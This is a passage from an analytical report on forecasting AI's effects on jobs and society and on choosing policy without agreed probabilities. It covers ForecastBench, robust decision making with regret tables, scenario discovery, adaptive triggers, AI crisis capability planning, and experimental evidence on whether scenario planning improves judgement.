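A second source of evidence is ForecastBench, which compares AI models with superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a score of 0.101. A forecaster who gave the correct outcome the same probability every time would need to give it about 72 per cent to match the superforecasters and 68 per cent to match GPT-4.5. By the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best models level with the superforecasters.

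*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) questions what part of that result means. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price, so a model that copies the price will do well. By 11 August 2026 the test had covered 527 forecasters, and of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. The allowance is needed because about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the price would pass a 5 per cent significance test by luck. The median superforecaster answer was one of the two that came closest to clearly beating the price, so the criticism applies to people as well. It concerns only ForecastBench, and the Metaculus contests between bots and professionals are separate evidence.

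The main attraction of AI forecasters for work on intermediate futures is that they can answer far more questions than a panel of experts would. A government could use a bot to estimate the probability of high unemployment under 500 combinations of policy and AI progress. However, the bots' track record comes from events a few months away. Many of them are also built on the same few models, so agreement among ten bots may be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters.

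### Why a good record may not carry over

A person who forecasts next year's test scores well may be poor at forecasting society in 2050. Sarma and colleagues make this point about AGI, and it applies equally to intermediate futures. Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. If someone well calibrated gives 20 events a 70 per cent chance each, about 14 should happen, but chance could easily produce anything from 10 to 18. On short questions a forecaster can collect hundreds of results in a few years. Forecasts for 2050 produce no results for 24 years, and 50 of them are not 50 independent tests, because most depend on how far AI has advanced by then.

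It is also unclear whom to ask. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the field but usually have no training in forecasting, while superforecasters can forecast but usually don't know the field, and that no evidence shows how to weight the two groups. Cooke's method could supply the weights if there were suitable test questions, but the ones available for judging forecasts of AI's effects in 2050 concern the next year or two. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment fairly robust signals. They give their lowest rating to forecasts of economic impact, a category that includes the economists' figures for 2050, because the disciplines disagree and nobody knows how fast AI will spread.

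Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's estimate of job losses is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of ten experts is typically off by 3.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the experts have read the same papers and use the same historical comparisons, the average is typically off by 7.4 points. Even a thousand of these experts would not get it below 7.

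The survey by Karger and colleagues may have encouraged shared errors by letting participants see an earlier panel's expectations before they gave probabilities for the three AI scenarios. That panel expected 29.8 per cent of its members to choose slow progress, 47.9 per cent moderate and 22.3 per cent rapid. The economists' own average for moderate progress was 47.4 per cent. The similarity may be a coincidence, and their average for rapid progress was well below the panel's figure. Collecting a private answer first, as Delphi and IDEA both do, would have revealed whether the earlier results had influenced them.

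Even when a scenario is carefully described, people can imagine different futures. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the superforecasters' median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 54.6 per cent. The ten who expected economic growth of at least 5 per cent a year by 2030 in that scenario had a median of 30 per cent, which would mean most adults were outside the workforce. The 22 who expected slower growth had a median of 59 per cent, a modest decline. The combined median describes neither group's view. A discussion round like the one in IDEA could show whether the two groups disagree about the economy or are imagining different AI systems.

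Labels such as "moderate" cause the same trouble when measuring AI progress. In the survey's slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but it has already done better than that in mathematics. The moderate scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people, which do not exist yet. If abilities are still this uneven in 2030, one expert could choose "rapid" because of the mathematics and another "slow" because of the robots. The economists were estimating which scenario a panel of experts would choose most often, so their 14 per cent for rapid progress combines uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about how the panel will use the word "rapid". Forecasters could instead rate mental work and robotics separately as slow, moderate or rapid, which would give nine combinations instead of three. One of these, rapid progress in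 mental work with slow progress in robotics, looks much more like late 2026 than any of the survey's scenarios.

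## How can one choose a policy without agreed probabilities?

People who cannot agree on probabilities can look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. The best-known way to find one is robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000. Analysts start with the policies and look for the futures in which each one fails, rather than picking a policy to suit a forecast as they ordinarily would. Two ministers who will never agree on how likely rapid AI progress is may still agree to reject a plan that fails whenever progress is rapid. Lempert, one of the method's inventors, says the goal is to cope with uncertainty through the choice of action rather than rely on science to remove it.

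### How robust decision making works

Suppose a national government is deciding how to help office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Its analysts would take these steps:

1. *List the parts of the problem.* These are the policies the government could adopt, the uncertainties it can't control (such as how fast AI improves), the relationships that connect policies and uncertainties to results, and the measures of a good result, such as workers' incomes and the cost to the state. The relationships usually take the form of a computer model.
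2. *Run every policy through many futures.* Each future is one combination of values for the uncertainties. Five policies and 2,000 futures make 10,000 runs.
3. *Find the conditions in which each policy fails.* A policy might do badly mainly when job losses are fast and benefit payments are slow.
4. *Revise the policies and run them again.* The analysts change a policy to deal with its failures, or add a new one.
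5. *Choose.* Ministers compare the remaining policies and decide which trade-offs they can accept.

The revision step matters because the best option may not be on the original list. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that governments deciding whether and how to use AI often have not identified all the options and consequences, and may not know what the decision problem includes.

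Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of climate policy shows the steps in practice. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*, the study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. It modelled many energy users whose decisions affected the economy and one another's later choices. Some inputs were well known, but others had only a plausible range, so the researchers used 1,611 combinations of values to represent the possible futures. They then focused on the five inputs that mattered most to the decision. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had differing preferences and new technologies either improved with scale or became better understood as people adopted them. Finally, the researchers searched the wider range of futures for counterexamples.

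Governments have used such methods too. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, report that the United States Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states on ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable, and that Costa Rica used robust decision making to evaluate its climate commitments. Flood planners in New Zealand and the Netherlands have used a related method. Some of the paper's authors helped develop these methods. The examples show that governments find the methods usable, but not that the resulting plans will turn out well.

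### Three policies compared by regret

Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. If V(p, f) is the value of policy p in future f, then

R(p, f) = max V(q, f) − V(p, f),

where the maximum is over every available policy q. A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret in any of the futures.

In this invented example, the government can wait, start a large retraining programme now, or follow a staged policy, which builds a benefit system now but makes payments only when job losses appear. Each cell gives the value of the result, with the regret in brackets.

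| | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | −20 (25) | 25 |
| Retrain now | −5 (15) | 6 (0) | 5 (0) | 15 |
| Staged policy | 7 (3) | 5 (1) | 0 (5) | 5 |

Waiting is best if progress is slow, because the government saves its money, but it is disastrous if progress is rapid. Retraining is best in the other two futures and wasteful in the slow one. The staged policy is never the best, but it is never more than 5 points behind the best policy. A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret would choose it.

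The calculation so far uses no probabilities. Adding them shows how much the choice depends on the forecast. The first row below uses the average probabilities from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, and the other two rows use invented probabilities.

| Slow / moderate / rapid | Wait | Retrain now | Staged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 / 47 / 14% | 2.04 | 1.57 | **5.08** |
| 80 / 15 / 5% | **7.30** | −2.85 | 6.35 |
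| 10 / 30 / 60% | −10.40 | **4.30** | 2.20 |

On the economists' figures, the staged policy has an expected value of 0.39 × 7 + 0.47 × 5 + 0.14 × 0 = 5.08, well above the others. If the chance of rapid progress stays at 14 per cent, the staged policy has the highest expected value whenever the chance of slow progress is above 12 per cent. Ministers could therefore choose it without agreeing on whether that chance is 30 or 50 per cent.

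Suppose one adviser believes the second row and another believes the third. They disagree about which policy is best, but both rank the staged policy second, so they can compromise on it without agreeing on a forecast. By their own estimates, its expected value is 0.95 points below that of the first adviser's favourite and 2.1 points below that of the second's. If either got their favourite instead, the other would expect a result at least 9 points worse than their own first choice.

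The government still has to decide how much regret is acceptable, and Mogensen and Thorstad found no general rule for this in the literature. If the limit is 5 points, only the staged policy is acceptable in all three futures. If it is 4, each policy is acceptable in two futures, so the test doesn't favour any of them. Analysts can also measure regret as a fraction of the best available result. The staged policy's regret in the rapid future is then 5/5, or 100 per cent, which sounds much worse than 5 points.

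### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Anyone can see from the table where a policy fails in three futures, but finding its failures across thousands of runs takes a systematic search. Analysts start by deciding which results are acceptable. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply in which the existing reservoirs had to meet demand in full with at least 95 per cent reliability. The researchers worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall that would push reliability below that level. Planners then needed only the probability that the climate would become too dry for the reservoirs. The break-even figure of 37.5 per cent for the city council's training college served a similar purpose.

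Scenario discovery extends this search to problems with many uncertainties. A computer looks through the runs for simple sets of conditions, called boxes, that contain many of a policy's failures and few of its successes. One common algorithm begins with a box around all the runs and repeatedly cuts away a thin slice from one side, choosing slices that leave failures more concentrated in what remains. Analysts judge a box by three things:

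- *Coverage* is the share of all the policy's failures that fall inside the box.
- *Density* is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.
- *Interpretability* means that people can understand the box, which usually requires it to have few conditions.

These aims conflict. A box around every run has 100 per cent coverage but does not show why the policy fails, while a tiny box may have 100 per cent density but miss most of the failures.

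Helgeson gives the example of Groves and Lempert's study of water supply in southern California, which compared 24 strategies using a model of urban water demand with 16 uncertain inputs. Their base plan was the best strategy under the state's official demand projections. They counted it as failing in a future if another strategy cost less by more than a set amount. Two boxes, defined by ranges of only three of the 16 inputs, contained 75 per cent of the failures. In "Soft Landing", the plan built too much supply, and in "Rapid Growth" it built too little. Failures made up 63 and 61 per cent of the runs in the two boxes, so the plan succeeded in more than a third of the runs in each. The search also covered only 500 futures, whereas testing every combination of just two values for each input would require 65,536.

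Suppose analysts test the staged benefit policy in 2,000 futures and it fails in 400. They find a box in which more than 3 per cent of office workers lose their jobs each year and the first payments take longer than six months to arrive. The box contains 360 futures, and the policy fails in 300 of them. Its density is 300/360, or 83 per cent, and its coverage is 300/400, or 75 per cent. The other 100 failures need a separate explanation.

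The government can change how long payments take, though it can't do much about the speed of AI progress. It could pass the payment rules in advance and test the computer system every year. If this changed the staged policy's values from 7, 5 and 0 to 6, 5 and 3, its maximum regret would fall from 5 to 4. The extra preparation would lower the policy's value by one point if progress were slow and raise it by three points if progress were rapid.

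Helgeson points out that this kind of search favours the policy it starts from, because the boxes describe that policy's failures and may not describe those of other policies well. Repeating the search from each serious option makes the comparison fairer, but it takes more time and gives ministers several descriptions of the same problem.

### Plans that change with the evidence

The staged policy is an adaptive plan, in which policymakers decide in advance how to change course as events become clearer. Such a plan needs signposts, which are observable signs of which future is approaching, and triggers, which are the signpost levels at which a prepared action begins. For example, the signpost could be the number of office workers who have been out of work for three months, and a 20 per cent rise in that number in a year could trigger payments.

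Helgeson illustrates the approach with Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, where the basic plan included a new runway and terminal. More noise was certain, so the planners could include insulation or compensation from the start. The Dutch airline KLM might move its main hub to Paris, so the airport could protect itself by attracting other airlines. Aircraft emissions were a signpost, and a rise of more than 10 per cent could trigger higher landing fees for the most polluting planes.

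A trigger is useful only if there is time to act after it. Suppose AI starts to displace 50,000 workers a month and a benefit system takes three years to build. If the government starts building when the losses begin, 1.8 million people will lose their jobs before anyone receives a payment. If the system already exists and officials need three months to confirm the trend, the number is 150,000.

False alarms are the opposite problem. If random variation gives a 2 per cent chance of crossing the trigger each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70 per cent. Requiring two high readings in a row would cut this to about 2 per cent but delay the response by a month. In real labour markets, high readings cluster in bad years, so the improvement would be smaller. An ordinary recession could also set off the trigger. That may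 be acceptable for benefits, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too, but it would be a poor reason to restrict AI.

### Which AI policies depend on how fast AI improves?

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their usefulness depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some policies are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts into government, testing AI systems, tracking what they can do and maintaining forums for international coordination. Others make sense mainly if the timeline is short, such as strict safety requirements in the near future, or if it is long, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs.

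Sarma and colleagues also match each area of policy to the evidence that should set its timing.

| Area | What should set the timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrations of dangerous abilities | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | Steady support on any timeline | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
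| Help for workers | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can measure these and adjust their response |

Help for workers still needs to be prepared early. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining capacity, money for better unemployment insurance, and benefits that move with a worker from job to job take years of legislation and administration. Their advice closely matches the staged policy of building capacity early and spending later. They add that retraining might fail if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, because there would be too few comparable new jobs. The plan should therefore include another kind of help besides retraining.

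Many people favour preparing for early AGI because being unprepared seems much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues think this argument can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough. Badly designed rules may protect large companies from smaller rivals, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions lost when research is discouraged. These risks are a reason to begin with measures that are useful on any timeline, but they don't show that every early safety rule is a mistake.

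Triggers also have a poor record in AI policy. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues observed that AI had passed professional examinations, exhausted tests designed to last for years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone had brought a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer to use indicators for continuing assessment and warn against treating them as automatic triggers.

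Elsewhere in the report they do recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. The two recommendations are compatible if meeting a trigger forces a review but doesn't dictate its outcome. Reviews would have to be frequent, since Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. Benefits are easier to trigger automatically because governments already know how to measure unemployment and pay people who qualify.

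*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that good governance can't rely on one forecast of AI progress to 2030, and similarly recommends controls that depend on conditions and regular revision. It proposes a framework and leaves much of the testing to later research, including more realistic evaluations of deployed systems and better public reporting of incidents.

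### Preparing for crises without ranking them

A government can also work out what it would need to do in many different crises, and build the abilities that are useful in most of them. Defence and emergency planners call this capability-based planning. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues proposed applying it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). As a warning, they cite pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

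Their scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for scenarios in the eight resulting combinations. They choose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They also list 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system.

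Raters first decide whether a capability applies in a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Ministers can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under a cautious rule, they would select only capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while under another they would select only those that can change the outcome of a crisis.

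Rating the full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios requires 1,820 assessments per rater. In the pilot, the research team rated 13 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under the rule that counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI qualified in 32 per cent. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally required preparation.

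Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. A government that improved only one of them might gain very little. It is useful to look for this kind of dependence, but the pilot is too small to establish that real crises have it, and Mengesha and colleagues say their rankings are tentative. Their method also has no triggers for deciding when to invest in a capability.

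The proposal concerns severe crises, some of which would end an intermediate future. None of the four classes is about job losses or falling wages. A labour ministry could apply the same procedure to its own scenarios, and might find that identifying displaced workers quickly helps in nearly all of them.

Others have proposed large simulations of AI policy, in which developers, governments and the public react to one another over tens of thousands of runs. In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues announced Explore Policy, a policy simulator that was still being incubated. These projects remain plans or early prototypes, and none has yet produced a tested AI policy. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues has produced some results, but they come from people's ratings rather than a simulation of how AI and society might develop.

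### Does the choice of futures bring probabilities back in?

Even when analysts assign no probabilities, their choice of futures weights the result. Suppose the government counts the futures in which each policy's regret is 4 or less. With one slow, one moderate and one rapid future, the three policies tie. If analysts write five versions of the rapid future and one of each of the others, retraining is acceptable in six of the seven futures, and the other two policies in only two. With five versions of the slow future instead, waiting and the staged policy are each acceptable in six, and retraining in only two.

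Mengesha and colleagues report a similar case in emergency planning, where 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. They accept that their own collection has the same effect, because without explicit weights the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting.

Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to the theory behind the method. Choosing the policy that is acceptable in the most futures is equivalent to giving every future the same probability and maximising the chance of an acceptable result. An older rule by Martin Starr counts probability assignments instead of futures. In the worked example, the staged policy has the highest expected value for about 59 per cent of the possible ways of dividing probability among the three futures, retraining for 35 per cent and waiting for 6.5 per cent. But these percentages depend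 on treating every division as equally credible, including one that gives rapid progress a 99 per cent chance.

Maximum regret avoids this problem, since listing the same future five times doesn't change the largest gap. But it still depends on which futures the analysts include. If they leave out slow progress, retraining has no regret and beats the staged policy.

A policy's maximum regret also depends on which other policies are included. Suppose someone proposes guaranteeing every office worker's salary for life, with values of −100, 0 and 20. This policy does not have the highest expected value under any of the three sets of probabilities above. But it raises the best available result in the rapid future from 5 to 20, so the staged policy's maximum regret rises to 20, while that of retraining stays at 15. Retraining now looks better than the staged policy because of a proposal the government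 does not intend to adopt. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to decide whether a result is good enough. An absolute standard, such as requiring that no displaced worker wait more than a month for support, would not change when someone added a policy to the list.

Defenders of robust choice can reply that expected-value calculations also need a list of futures and policies, so they are open to some of the same mistakes. The best remedy is to publish the lists, let opponents add to them, and see whether the recommendation changes. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry about hidden probabilities may have an answer. They compare robust choice to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each future, or each credible set of probabilities, acts as a voter. The comparison helps show why an acceptable compromise is appealing, but someone still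 has to decide which futures or sets of probabilities to include.

### Can anyone model AI and society well enough?

Much of the success of robust decision making has come in water and climate planning, where analysts have good models for at least part of the problem. They know, for example, that water entering a reservoir has to stay there, flow out or evaporate. They have no comparable law for predicting what happens to a claims handler when software can do her work. A model of AI policy would have to make assumptions about AI's economic effects, and the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed more about those effects than about how fast AI would improve.

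Defenders answer that a model can help with a decision even if it can't predict the outcome. RAND researchers had this argument in 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British task force set sail. Sceptics challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to use them to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered how such insight was useful. Proponents of robust decision making later answered that the sceptics had set the wrong test. A model that couldn't predict the war might still have helped the British decide which forces to bring, for example by showing that a plan depended on enemy missiles missing.

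That is a good reply if the model includes the important possibilities. A simulation that assumes displaced workers always find new jobs at their old pay will never show a future in which the number of jobs stays steady while pay collapses, however many times analysts run it. They can use several rival models and treat the choice between them as another uncertainty, but all of the models may share a mistake.

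For AI and jobs, a small table with visible assumptions may currently be more useful than a large simulation. Officials can also list a plan's load-bearing assumptions, the ones that must hold for the plan to work, which anyone can question without running a model. The staged policy assumes that the government can detect job losses within a few months, that it can identify the people who lost their jobs, and that it will still have enough tax revenue to pay them.

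### Why not use rough probabilities?

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't fix precise probabilities, but he still recommends estimating them as well as possible and maximising expected value. His position, which Mogensen and Thorstad discuss as an alternative to robust choice, is close to that of Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives. On this view, a government that refuses to state its probabilities still acts as if it had some. For example, if it thinks moderate progress has a 15 per cent chance and prefers the staged policy to waiting, it acts as if rapid progress has more than about a 9 per cent chance.

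A Bayesian can also account for caution. At probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, waiting scores 7.30 and the staged policy 6.35. Someone who feels that waiting is too dangerous may think the bad outcome is worse than −20. If its value were below −39, the staged policy would have the higher expected value. Adaptive plans do not require a new theory either, since an expected-value calculation can include the benefit of learning more before spending the money. These strong points make robust decision making look more like preparation for the final calculation than a rival theory.

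The main reply is that a policy that is best on one rough estimate may be terrible on another that fits the evidence equally well. A government that used probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent would wait. But under 10, 30 and 60 per cent, which might be equally defensible, waiting would have an expected value of −10.40, and the government ought to know that before it chooses. It could find out by checking the result against several sets of probabilities, as a careful Bayesian would do anyway. A government is also a group of people with different beliefs, so it may have no single best estimate to use. It could average its members' estimates, but those who lose the argument may then reject the policy along with the forecast.

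The two approaches can work together. Robalino and Lempert, for instance, mapped which climate policy was better under different probabilities of severe damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions. A combination of taxes and subsidies was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. Readers could find their own estimates on the map, and those with very different estimates could find that they favoured the same policy.

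The remaining disagreement is partly about what robust decision making is for. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), considers whether such methods are new standards for what makes a decision right or practical procedures that help institutions choose well. If robustness is a standard of rightness, its supporters have to show why the staged policy can be the right choice even when everyone accepts probabilities that favour waiting. That is hard to defend unless the values in the table leave something out. If robustness is a procedure, they only have to show that governments make better decisions with it than without it. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is little evidence of this for long-term policy, because the tools are recent and their effects will take decades to appear. The studies they cite look instead at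 how decision-makers use and view the tools today.

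## Does scenario planning improve judgement and decisions?

Scenario planning can make people more willing to choose flexible plans, but it can also make their probability estimates worse. The evidence comes from a few experiments, and hardly any of it concerns how the decisions turned out. Companies adopted the method long before anyone tested it properly. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, said they used it. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all of them with students.

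### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

In experiments that Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a confidence range for each. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. The experiments had no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

A student might forecast a profit margin of 8 per cent with a range of 7 to 9 per cent, then later widen the range to 4 to 11 per cent. The wider range is better if the student was overconfident, because the true figure would often have fallen outside the first one. If the first range was already about right, widening it only makes the forecast less informative.

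Schoemaker thinks the benefit comes from using one bias against another. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, as the experiment about Linda the bank teller showed. A vivid account of a price war therefore makes a very low profit margin seem more plausible, which widens a range of estimates that was probably too narrow. But the result is about right only if the two biases happen to be similar in size.

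Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite effect in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group may explain the difference, or that Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects, which they had chosen themselves. The two experiments also measured confidence differently. A good scenario gives reasons for the central forecast and reasons why it might fail, so a student could feel surer of a central forecast of 8 per cent and still accept that 4 per cent is possible.

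In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested a different bias on 252 graduate management students. Framing bias occurs when people choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. For example, a manager might approve a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject the same plan if it "loses 400 of 600". Scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved decision quality more than the usual strategic planning tools did. The comparison is a strength, because any structured exercise might have helped somewhat. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People often feel pleased with their decisions after an interesting exercise, even when those decisions are poor.

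### What happened when experts judged real investments?

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops with American transport agencies to get evidence from people who knew the subject. The agencies were considering which ports, railways, highways and other freight infrastructure to invest in for the next 30 years. The participants included shippers, hauliers, planners and consultants, who were told that their advice would feed into the agency's plans.

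A few days before each workshop, the experts gave advice on the investments. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of employers in every group. Each group spent the morning discussing its own scenario. Every member divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. After lunch, the groups watched videos of all the scenarios and compared their results. In the first two workshops, the experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

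Average confidence hardly changed. At an ocean port, where the experts judged 15 investments, it was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent afterwards. But 198 of the 285 individual judgements (about 70 per cent) changed, with some people becoming more confident and others less. It is unclear how much of this was due to the scenarios, because there was again no control group and people rarely give identical answers twice on a seven-point scale.

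In the morning session, experts who changed their judgements tended to move in the direction their own scenario favoured. At the port, 63 per cent of changed judgements about investments that had looked useful in the expert's scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments that had looked wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. This is partly circular, since the experts who changed their minds had also cast the votes that decided which investments counted as useful. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of planning with a single scenario. The city council from the earlier example might turn against the college only because the one scenario it read was the one in which thousands of clerks lose their jobs before the college opens.

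Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent for the whole group. Stubbornness may explain some of the difference, but a person who is already certain can also move in only one direction, towards less certainty.

The clearest change was in the kind of plan people preferred. In the workshop at a federal agency, 27 experts chose one of four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for that type and choosing projects later.

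| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible (specific projects) | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible (money set aside) | 7% | 11% |

Half of the choices were still for specific projects, perhaps because the condition of American roads and bridges was so poor that the experts thought some projects could not wait. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, so they are much weaker evidence than 351 independent answers would be. The researchers also pointed out in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at what they were looking for.

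The study also doesn't show that the flexible choices were better. Flexibility usually means giving something up. In the earlier table of three policies, the staged policy was worth three points less than waiting if AI progress turned out to be slow. A workshop that makes people notice the value of keeping options open could also lead them to give up too much for it.

### Why did Tetlock's experts give probabilities of 158 per cent?

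The best-known evidence against scenarios comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tried them on political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a summary on Econlib (2006), he had the experts imagine many possible futures for the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

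This can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the city will lose a large share of its office jobs by 2035. At a workshop, she then has to imagine four ways the jobs might be lost and say how likely each is to be the main cause.

| | First answer | After imagining the causes |
|---|---|---|
| The big insurer automates its claims department | | 15% |
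| Local firms lose their customers to rivals run mostly by AI | | 13% |
| Banks replace their back-office staff | | 12% |
| Public agencies cut their clerical staff | | 10% |
| **Large fall in office jobs** | **30%** | **50%** |
| **No large fall** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Total** | **100%** | **120%** |

Each of the four figures looks modest, but together they come to 50 per cent. Tetlock's explanation is that people find it harder and harder to keep the other outcomes in mind as they follow a vivid, believable story. The adviser has a clear picture of the insurer's empty offices but none of an ordinary year in which little happens to the company.

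Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent doesn't fully solve the problem. If she divides each one by 1.2, the chance of a large fall becomes 42 per cent, 12 points higher than her first answer, although she has learned nothing new about the city. If she had also imagined as many reasons why the jobs might survive, the 70 per cent would probably have risen too, and rescaling would have brought her closer to her first answer. A group that writes three stories about disruption and one about stability should expect its estimates to lean towards disruption.

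Tetlock's exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158 per cent, which was wrong whatever happened. The exercise covered only two subjects, and a method that makes people take upheaval more seriously will tend to score badly wherever upheaval doesn't occur. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise might have made the forecasts more accurate.

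The people most affected were open-minded experts working on their own specialty. Tetlock calls open-minded experts "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and contrasts them with "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Foxes were the better forecasters in most of his research. A fox who knows Canada well can imagine many detailed ways it could break up and takes each seriously, whereas a hedgehog dismisses the odd ones. This matters for AI because attendees at AI scenario workshops are often specialists chosen partly for their open-mindedness.

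Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results conflict less than they appear to, because in both cases imagining detailed futures made unusual outcomes seem more likely. That helps people whose range of outcomes is too narrow but harms people whose probabilities were already reasonable.

### Can training prevent the damage?

Tetlock and his colleagues later ran a larger test in the first year of the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament, which began in September 2011. They randomly assigned forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). The course also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving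 probabilities that add up to more than one, two errors that had occurred in Tetlock's earlier exercise.

This time, scenario training was associated with better forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports average Brier scores for forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions. The 152 people without training scored 0.42, and the 113 with scenario training scored 0.38, an improvement of 11 per cent. The 119 with probability training did 10 per cent better than the untrained group. The tournament's scores count both the event and its opposite, so for yes-or-no questions they must be halved, to 0.21 and 0.19, to compare them with the Brier scores given earlier. The difference is roughly that between always giving the correct answer a 54 per cent chance and always giving it 56 per cent. This is a small gain, but a worthwhile one for 45 minutes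 of training.

Mellers and colleagues analysed a larger group, which included people who worked in teams or could see other people's forecasts. They also found that scenario training was better than none, but in their analysis probability training was better still. For questions that stayed open for at least a month, the advantage of scenario training over no training was largest in the first week. Among team forecasters, the scores that week (lower is better) were 0.36 with scenario training and 0.42 with no training. In the last week they were 0.24 and 0.22, so the trained forecasters did slightly worse. Imagining alternatives may be most useful when little news is available, though differences this small could be partly chance.

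The experiment tested a whole course, so it doesn't show whether the scenarios or the warnings helped. The forecasting questions stayed open for about three months on average, and most could be answered clearly, such as whether a particular leader would leave office. The result shows that people can learn to use scenarios without ruining their short-term forecasts. It is unknown whether this also works for long-range questions, such as what wages will be in 2045.

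### Do organisations that use scenarios make better decisions?

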